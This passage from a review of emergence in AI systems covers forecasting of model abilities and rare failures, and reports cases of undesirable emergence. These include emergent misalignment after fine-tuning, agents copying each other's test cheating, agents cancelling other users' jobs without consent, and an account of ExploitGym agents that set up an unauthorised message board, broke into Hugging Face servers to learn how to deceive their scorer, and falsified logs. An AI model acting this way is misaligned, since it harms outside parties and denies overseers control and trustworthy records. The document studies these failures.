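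*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends several checks before claiming emergence. Researchers should use a continuous score where possible, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts, remove the solved examples, and look for measures inside the network that change before the visible jump. Outside researchers can't always run these checks. Schaeffer and colleagues, for example, could not rescore PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla because the companies that built them gave the public no access.

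The consequences of an AI system can jump even when its score rises smoothly. Suppose an AI agent can break into a company's network only by completing 50 steps in a row, and it cannot recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts. At 95% it succeeds in 8%, and at 99% in 61%. A nine-point rise in the score per step therefore turns success from a rare event into the usual outcome. The score per step is better for predicting what the next model might do, but the company's losses depend on how many attacks succeed.

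## Whether emergent behaviour must be unexpected

A jump in a model's ability is most troubling when nobody expected it, and some researchers call behaviour "emergent" only if it surprises an observer. Others, including Kopetz and colleagues, prefer a definition that doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The dispute matters less if testers record their expectations before a test, because they can then report who was surprised by a behaviour and by how much.

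### A test that requires surprise

Researchers in artificial life build simulated creatures and robots and watch what they do. Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999), in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, objected that their colleagues used "emergent" too freely. When an accounting program does something odd, a programmer looks for the bug, but a researcher whose simulated creatures do something odd may simply announce emergence and move on. They proposed a test with three conditions:

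- Design: the designer builds the system by specifying local interactions between its parts.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole system in different terms.
- Surprise: the link between the design and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

Langton's ant meets the requirement that emergent behaviour be unexpected. This simulated ant moves one cell at a time across a grid of black and white cells. On a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left; on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Over tens of thousands of moves, it builds a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction. The highway surprises even people who know the rules.

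A robot that follows walls by combining two simple behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, fails the test that emergent behaviour must be unexpected. The researcher Luc Steels called the wall-following emergent because the robot never senses or uses its distance from the wall as such. Ronald and colleagues reply that anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily work out that the robot will follow walls.

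Not every passing surprise counts under this test, because people are easy to surprise. The test depends on how hard the observer finds it to connect the design with the behaviour. This is close to Axelsson's view that emergence depends on how hard a behaviour is to derive.

The test works less well for trained neural networks. Nobody can work out a language model's abilities from its parameters, so almost anything it does would pass. Developers base their expectations mostly on earlier models and only partly on the design.

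### Surprise that fades or differs between observers

Simulated flocks of birds show the main weakness of the surprise test. Each bird follows three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their direction and stay near them. The flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and reunites. The simulated birds behave exactly as they did in 1987, but Ronald and colleagues accept that what was a clear case of emergence then may no longer be one, because the technique has become so common in computer graphics.

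If emergent behaviour had to be unexpected, testers' lists of a system's emergent failures would get shorter as staff became more experienced, even if the failures continued. The lists would also differ between observers, which is why Kopetz and colleagues left surprise out of their definition.

Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, accept that emergence depends on the observer. Their example is six agents that move round a circle, evenly spaced. An observer who sees only the movement could explain it in several ways:

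| What the observer believes | Classification |
|---|---|
| The six are parts of one rotating object | No emergence |
| Outside forces carry six separate objects round | Nominal emergence |
| Each agent turns one way if it sees another agent and the other way if it does not | Weak emergence |
| Each agent runs a controller designed to form the circle | Weak emergence |

Vega and Nowzari conclude that two observers can disagree about whether emergence occurred in the same system at the same time. But at most one of these explanations can be true of any particular six agents, and inspecting the agents could show which. The example therefore gives more support to the view that watching a system is not enough to classify it than to the view that the classification is subjective.

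*A Turing test for emergence* ranks emergent behaviour by what people can control. A glider is a small pattern that travels across the grid in the Game of Life. Nobody can steer one without changing the cells or their rules, so Boschetti and Gray class it as mere pattern formation. A market price ranks higher because traders respond to it and a government can intervene in it. A person ranks highest, since you can ask a friend to play some music without knowing anything about the friend's cells. This ranking has little to do with surprise, as few people are surprised that markets have prices. It could help an engineer decide whether to change a system's parts or act on the whole.

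### Writing the forecast down

Both sides could accept that a behaviour is "unexpected" relative to a stated forecast by a specified party. Ronald and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that researchers who see emergence as a departure from expectations should document those expectations beforehand. Kopetz and colleagues could also agree, because they would still decide separately whether the behaviour is emergent.

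Before a test, each forecaster gives a probability that each behaviour on a list will occur. Each behaviour has to be described precisely enough for two people to agree afterwards on whether it occurred. The record should also give the date, the version of the configured system, the length of the test and what the forecaster knew. A last entry can cover any serious behaviour not listed, with a named person to judge what counts.

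After the test, each forecast receives a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. This is the same formula as a language model's loss. It rewards honesty because forecasters who believe that a behaviour has probability q but state s have an expected penalty of −q ln s − (1 − q) ln(1 − s), which is lowest when s = q. A forecaster who calls something impossible receives an infinite penalty if it happens.

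Suppose a delivery company is about to test 20 AI agents that share a fleet of vans and a budget. The developer and an outside tester each make four forecasts for a one-week trial:

| Behaviour | Developer's forecast | Tester's forecast | Happened? | Developer's penalty | Tester's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents book the same van | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| The agents together exceed the budget | 5% | 30% | Yes | 3.00 | 1.20 |
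| Agents wait for each other for over ten minutes | 10% | 20% | No | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Something serious that is not on the list | 10% | 40% | No | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Average | | | | 0.93 | 0.54 |

If the developer and the tester had agreed to call a behaviour unexpected when a person's forecast gave it less than a 10% chance, the overspending would be unexpected for the developer but not for the tester. Both can still call it emergent if no agent could exceed the budget alone.

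Someone who answered 50% every time would have an average penalty of 0.69. The developer did worse than that and the tester did better. Four forecasts are too few to judge either of them, because events with a 5% chance happen one time in 20. Scores over many tests would show whose forecasts deserve more weight.

### Forecasting what a larger model can do

Whether a new ability must be a surprise depends on how well developers can forecast it. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) looked for the rare successes of small models using a method called PassUntil, which samples answers to each question until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. For example, two correct answers in 40,000 attempts give an estimated success rate of 0.005%.

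They then assumed that the success rate follows exp(−cN^−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this curve into a straight line, which they fitted to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and extended to one with 2.4 billion. They fitted the curve to the average score and to each question separately, also using the loss on correct answers where successes were too rare.

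| Task | Actual success rate | Error, fitted to the average | Error, fitted to each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, models trained on code | 5.99% | 9% | 0.05% |
| Writing code, models trained on mixed text | 4.28% | 21% | 3% |
| Working out dates | 0.35% | 9% | 2% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.26% | 9% | 19% |

The errors are percentages of the actual rate. Hu and colleagues highlight the 0.05% error, but it's the best of several results. The larger model also had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the largest one used in the fit. The method doesn't yet work for multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

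On five of eight further tasks, which tested learning from unusual examples in the prompt, performance improved faster and faster as models grew, so a straight-line forecast would have been too low. Hu and colleagues prove that a need for several reasoning steps can't explain this acceleration, because if every step follows the formula, the hardest step eventually limits performance on the whole task. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that improves faster with size takes over. This idea fits the curves, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

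Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when an ability would appear by using models that still scored at about chance. When they trained such a model further on examples of the task, it began to succeed at a higher loss than it would have needed with prompting alone. More examples moved this threshold further. They fitted the formula

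E(D) = k(ln D)^α + C,

where E is the loss at which the ability appears, D is the number of training examples, and k, α and C are fitted constants. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt gives a forecast for a model without the extra training.

They fitted the formula to saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one, and often much closer. An error of 0.1 can still matter, because the loss formula for the 400 models described earlier implies that reducing loss from 2.2 to 2.1 takes about four times as much computation if developers balance model size and the amount of training text. This estimate is rough, since that loss formula comes from different models.

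The forecasts also did not reach far ahead. Snell and colleagues gradually removed the most capable copies from the fit to see when the method would fail:

| Task | How much more computation the first model with the ability used |
|---|---|
| MMLU exams | 4.3 times |
| Grade-school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| Common-sense questions | 1.9 times |

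Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which extrapolated to 1,000 times more compute but covered abilities that smaller models already had. Snell and colleagues also forecast that Llama 2 would start to solve a difficult set of programming problems at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

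### Why such forecasts fail

Even a good forecast of the average result can be wrong about a single training run. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a superficial rule based on word order. Of 80 six-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, most applied the correct rule every time on new sentences but some never applied it, so an average score would describe neither group.

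The 80 runs in the MMLU experiments had similar training losses, with no sign of separate groups, but their results on the questions fell into clusters. A developer who trains one large model therefore needs to forecast both the chance that the run acquires the skill and how well the model will perform if it does.

Many tasks don't follow a simple trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped, were noisy or showed no trend.

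Some of these failures depend on the experiment. One set of common-sense questions showed an irregular trend in one study and a clean one in another, which used more answer choices. A reading test seemed to show no trend across models with a narrow range of losses, but showed one across a wider range. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which of two training datasets looked better. So 39% is not a fixed limit on what can be forecast, but a developer needs to check that a trend exists before relying on it.

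*Small-Scale Experiments*, a 2026 review of the evidence, also describes the results as mixed. In the most encouraging finding it cites, Mayilvahanan and colleagues went further than Du and colleagues and found that loss corresponds to capability even when architecture and tokenization change, provided that the training data stay the same. Developers often change their training data between models, so this finding is of limited help to them.

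### From a small test to millions of users

A behaviour can also surprise a developer because many more people use a model than test it. A harmful answer with a 1 in 100,000 chance on each query would probably not appear in a test of 1,000 queries, but it would almost certainly appear among a million users who each send one query. Testing can miss a deadlock that depends on rare timing for the same reason.

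In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for warning signs in tests where nothing had gone wrong. A model that refuses a request may still have a small probability of complying if someone asks again. The researchers estimated this probability, p, for each query in a small test and used the ten highest values to forecast the highest value in a much larger set of queries.

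The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values. Under its assumptions, if p is the probability that the worst query produces the behaviour, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in a million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, the chance is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

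Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for help in making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the numbers of queries they tried, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

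A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true figure could be 1 in 100 when the forecast is 1 in 1,000. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful output, although a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues assumed throughout that the later queries would be of the same kind as those in the test, which would not be true if attackers learned from their failures.

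In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for rare behaviour in stages. Their method, RareTrap, starts with random prompts, keeps those with the worst results, and makes small changes to them to find worse ones. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, prompts that survive three stages represent about 1 in 1,000 of the original distribution. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced extremely long answers. The prompts are random strings of tokens, and the estimates changed substantially with the procedure used to choose the tokens. The estimates are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but Eshra and colleagues say they don't show how often users will see the behaviour.

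### Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use more closely. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. The share of replacements that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will show it in real use.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, evaluated this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about the use of tools. They preregistered their hypotheses and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. However, they had updated the method after the model's release. They scored the forecasts with a logarithmic penalty like the one in the delivery example, applied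 to counts of misbehaviour.

Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

A high correlation is easier to achieve when some misbehaviours are always common and others always rare. Williams and colleagues therefore compared their forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, their method did better than this assumption on 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be.

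The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might reduce. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

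People outside OpenAI can also use the method, but less accurately. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 when public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced OpenAI's own recent data.

### Behaviour that nobody has named

Developers can now forecast averages, such as loss and the rates of common misbehaviours, fairly well. They forecast particular abilities less accurately, especially those that smaller models do not show. They cannot forecast a behaviour that nobody has thought to describe, because all of these forecasting methods need a task to score or a misbehaviour to count.

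Some behaviours are too strange for anyone to list in advance. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* describes an early version of ChatGPT that defined "distribute" when users asked it to repeat the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". More serious surprises include emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones.

Even if a behaviour is on the list, not finding it in tests is weak evidence that the model lacks it. The Centre for Future Generations points out that a model that tells no lies in 100 tests might still lie in other situations.

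A forecaster can still estimate the chance of some unlisted behaviour, as in the last row of the delivery example. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 3 or more of every 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. Their automated search of real conversations found none. Such a search could easily miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

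Searching the simulated conversations before release can also identify a behaviour that no one had named. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that their search would have caught it before that model's release. This is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, so it provides little evidence about rarer ones. The search also starts from conversations with an older model, so it could miss behaviour that appears only when a new model has new tools or people use it in new ways.

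## What undesirable emergence has looked like in models and groups of agents

A behaviour can be surprising without being undesirable. One view is that harm depends on the setting, including who uses the system, what they use it on, and with whose permission. Another is that some behaviours, such as advising people to commit crimes, are bad almost anywhere. Cases from 2025 and 2026 give some support to both views.

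### One ability in two settings

OpenAI tests how well its models can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the events of summer 2026, the company turns off some safeguards during these tests because it needs to know a model's full ability before deciding what protection the released product needs.

In late June 2026, AI agents taking such a test found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the program that supplied their software packages, and used it to gain an administrator's powers. OpenAI later reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that develops Artifactory. The agents did harm by exploiting the flaw, but their discovery was also useful because JFrog could then repair it. In July, agents used the same ability to find and exploit flaws when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI still recommends that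 organisations continually use AI agents to attack the organisations' own systems, to find weaknesses before criminals do.

A test of this capability therefore can't show whether it is desirable, because that also depends on whose software the system can reach, whether the owner has agreed, and who learns about the flaw. A propensity to attack without permission is closer to being harmful in itself.

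### Emergent misalignment in single models

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the best-known case of an undesirable propensity emerging in a single model. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak, which gets a model to comply with a harmful request. A model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harm while its answers to open-ended questions get worse, so a tester who checked only for refusals could miss the change.

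Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it to eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. They trained copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then asked the copies 44 questions that might draw out misbehaviour. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

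Copies trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. Wang and colleagues also varied the kind of training:

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong advice, given to a model without safety training | Broad misalignment |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong advice | Broad misalignment |
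| A mixture of correct and wrong advice | Depended on the share of wrong advice |
| Cheating on real programming tasks | No broad misalignment, but more deception and sabotage of oversight |
| Text written by people | Broad misalignment only if the trained model was slightly incoherent or the original was slightly misaligned |
| 200 harmless examples, after training on insecure code | The misalignment disappeared |

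The reinforcement learning result is important because that method gives a model only a score for each answer, not an example to imitate, so the model could not have picked up a malicious style from the training answers. Wang and colleagues infer that training can easily produce broad misalignment, perhaps because the original model already contains something like it.

These results are rates because a model can answer one question maliciously and the next normally. Even the version of GPT-4o without safety training scored 7% for misalignment before it received any wrong advice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They found that how a model's internal activity responded to a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards.

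The rate also depends on how researchers count. Wang and colleagues counted only malicious answers and those that promoted illegal or unethical acts, so a wish for more power did not count. They also replaced incoherent answers with new ones. If 12 of a model's 100 answers are malicious and 40 others are incoherent, the rate is 12% of all answers but 20% of the coherent ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that scores for the same answers shift substantially with the judge or the threshold, and can fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Comparing the model with one trained on matched harmless data helps to distinguish them.

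In *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for behaviours such as deception and cheating. They detected a risk in 14% to 73% of scenarios, depending on the model. Newer models did much better, but Kumarage and colleagues warn that those models may have become better at recognising tests.

### What researchers know about the cause

To find out what training had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They picked 1,000 of 2.1 million features, partly by how much their activity had risen after training on wrong advice, and tested what each one did. Of the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment, the most powerful corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment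 in the fine-tuned copies.

This feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, sometimes before the models' answers showed a problem. Developers could therefore use it as an early warning, unlike the measure that Nanda and colleagues derived for grokking, which required the finished network.

Later work traced such features to the text that models learn from before fine-tuning. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four openly available models. By strengthening single features, they produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in previously well-behaved models. They searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) strengthens the case by identifying the relevant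 internal directions before any misaligned version of the model existed and comparing them with random directions.

These experiments show that a model already has the capacity to act like a villain and that fine-tuning can activate it. They explain less well why training on insecure code would make a model act like a villain rather than just a bad programmer, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats that question as open.

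Emergent misalignment does not fit the 2022 definition of a scale-emergent ability, because it is a propensity rather than an ability and appears in models of many sizes. It comes closer to Krakauer and colleagues' standard, since one internal feature influences answers on many subjects, though they would also want evidence that the model's other internal details add little to predictions of those answers. Engineers could call it emergent because the concept of malice does not apply to a single parameter. The harm was unexpected at first, but developers who fine-tune a model can now expect it and test for it.

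The researchers measured what deliberately altered models wrote, not harm to users. Their results suggest that the effect can appear across many subjects and that developers can reverse it with little effort once they notice it. A company that tested its car-advice model only on questions about cars might not notice it.

### Agents that compete for a shared resource

Darius and colleagues, like Kopetz and colleagues, judge effects by the goal of the whole system. They describe patterns in groups of agents such as market swings caused by agents that trade separately, emerging social norms, and communication that nobody designed. Similar cases have occurred in recent experiments and in one real attack.

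*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies what happens when several people each send their own agent to use the same resource. Its 77 scenarios compare a team of such agents with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In one setting, researchers share a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, programmers have to get their code accepted before a deadline. In a third, a fully booked clinic has to move routine appointments to make room for urgent patients.

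| Setting and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: value of completed work | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code deadline: value of accepted code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The first two rows give percentages of the best possible result, and the agents in these teams could message one another. The clinic figures are for scenarios in which facts about a patient arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, Opus 5's failure rate was 30% with a team and 15% with a coordinator. The gap was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which failed 43% of the time with a team and 7% with a coordinator.

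The coordinator does better partly because it receives every request directly, but missing information explains only some of the clinic failures. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed an urgent patient's deadline, the agent responsible had all the facts about the patient's urgency when it last acted. Many of these agents booked the patient for a later day instead of displacing someone with a routine appointment. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to displace routine appointments in such cases, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the team's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator achieved 84.3% without them.

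Without communication, teams sharing the budget achieved only 7% of the best possible result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes, Opus 5's teams did better without messages. In another setting, where agents placed group orders and bookings, the agent that completed the order had usually been sent the relevant request but often hadn't read it. When the order was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed attempts succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers just reran them.

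Teams sharing a budget did worse as they grew. When team size rose from four to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved results at every size.

In the budget setting, agents running some GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per session. Those sessions usually produced more total value than sessions of the same scenario without interference. Whether the behaviour was desirable therefore depends on whose goal counts, because it could help the group while harming the person whose job an agent cancelled.

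Engineers following Kopetz and colleagues would call this interference emergent, because an agent working alone has no other agent's job to cancel. A coordinator can also miss an appointment, so a higher rate of missed appointments would count as resultant rather than emergent. The harm was mostly expected, since people have long known that users compete for shared resources. The study measured consequences more directly than most tests of models do, though its patients and researchers were simulated.

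### Teams in which nobody takes responsibility

Agents that share a goal can also fail each other. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team had a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model.

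The instructions set two goals that no program could meet together: catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500)/100, or $1,445.

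Teams of agents tended to give up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases that was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or a team on one task, would have been a poor guide to how a team would do on another task.

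Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers concentrated on their own modules, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it was missing patients or try to fix it. Across the models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. The difference shrank to 4 points after the researchers controlled for those three behaviours.

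A weakness of that analysis is that the AI model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. The researchers told the model to disregard the outcome, but it may still have influenced the labels. Experiments that changed the teams give better evidence. Making one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Group chats and having agents review each other's work were less reliable. On the news task, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly.

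A lone agent can also build a program that misses sepsis, so the missed cases are not a new kind of behaviour. The gap between what each agent would have fixed alone and what the team left unfixed is a better candidate for emergence, because it requires a division of work. Earlier research had found that teams could be less safe, but not by how much in each case, so the result fits the Gaudí project's category of behaviour that people foresaw but underestimated. No real patient was at risk. Teams that caught fewer cases also spent less, so calling the result worse means putting patients' lives before the budget, as most hospitals presumably would.

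### Cheating that spreads between agents

Norms can form among agents when they see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to tailor their code to the test and to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

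When they worked alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 with a shared record of earlier submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of these agents cheated.

A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the teams' instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it. A tester who had compared only the original teams and lone agents would have wrongly attributed the effect of the prompt to teamwork.

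The later spread did depend on other agents. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated, perhaps because a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and none of the submissions carried a label. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the final share of agents cheating was 12%.

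In another experiment, such warnings were less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated in that case, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests.

Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat again within the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

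Engineers would call the spread emergent, since a behaviour cannot pass between agents when there is only one. Riedl and Rosas might not, because their criterion requires synergy and agents that copy their neighbours produce redundant information. A developer who had tested only lone agents would not have expected the spread, but Vaid had predicted it. The cheating harmed nobody in these exercises, but in a real project it could leave many pieces of faulty software that had all passed the same check.

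### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 set up their own means of communication. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and had meant to isolate them from one another. Two outside groups, the AI evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

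Many of these agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without doing the tasks. But they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up a check on how answers were obtained, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the ones they already had.

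METR reports that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they tended to help their peers. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

This division of labour is the strongest evidence that the group could do things its members could not do alone. METR judges that even long-running agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones by themselves. However, nobody ran the same test with truly isolated agents, so this case lacks the comparison that the experiments had. The group never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR examined.

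The agents' training also contributed. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, an internal research prototype. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, which is useful, but it thinks the habit of communicating spread from there to unapproved channels, where it was dangerous.

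This is the case that best fits the systems engineers' view of emergence, because coordination is a property of the group. It may also involve synergy, since the agents combined different pieces of information, but nobody has measured that. In the group guessing experiment, by contrast, agents coordinated without any messages.

The attack was unexpected for the OpenAI leaders responsible for handling incidents, although others in the company had seen earlier signs. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators also described being surprised by parts of the incident and called it "a major warning shot". But OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June, responders linked unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, and the leaders did not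 grasp the board's significance.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its side until 19 July. Some agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions, mostly in small tests, which makes it harder to establish what happened. METR's team had only six days on site, could not question the main model and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts.

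OpenAI argues that the setting made a large difference, since the agents lacked the instructions and monitoring that come with its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, adding the standard product instructions and software reduced the models' propensity to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. This evidence comes from the company itself, but it is plausible and supports the view that a propensity depends on the whole configured system, not only on the model.

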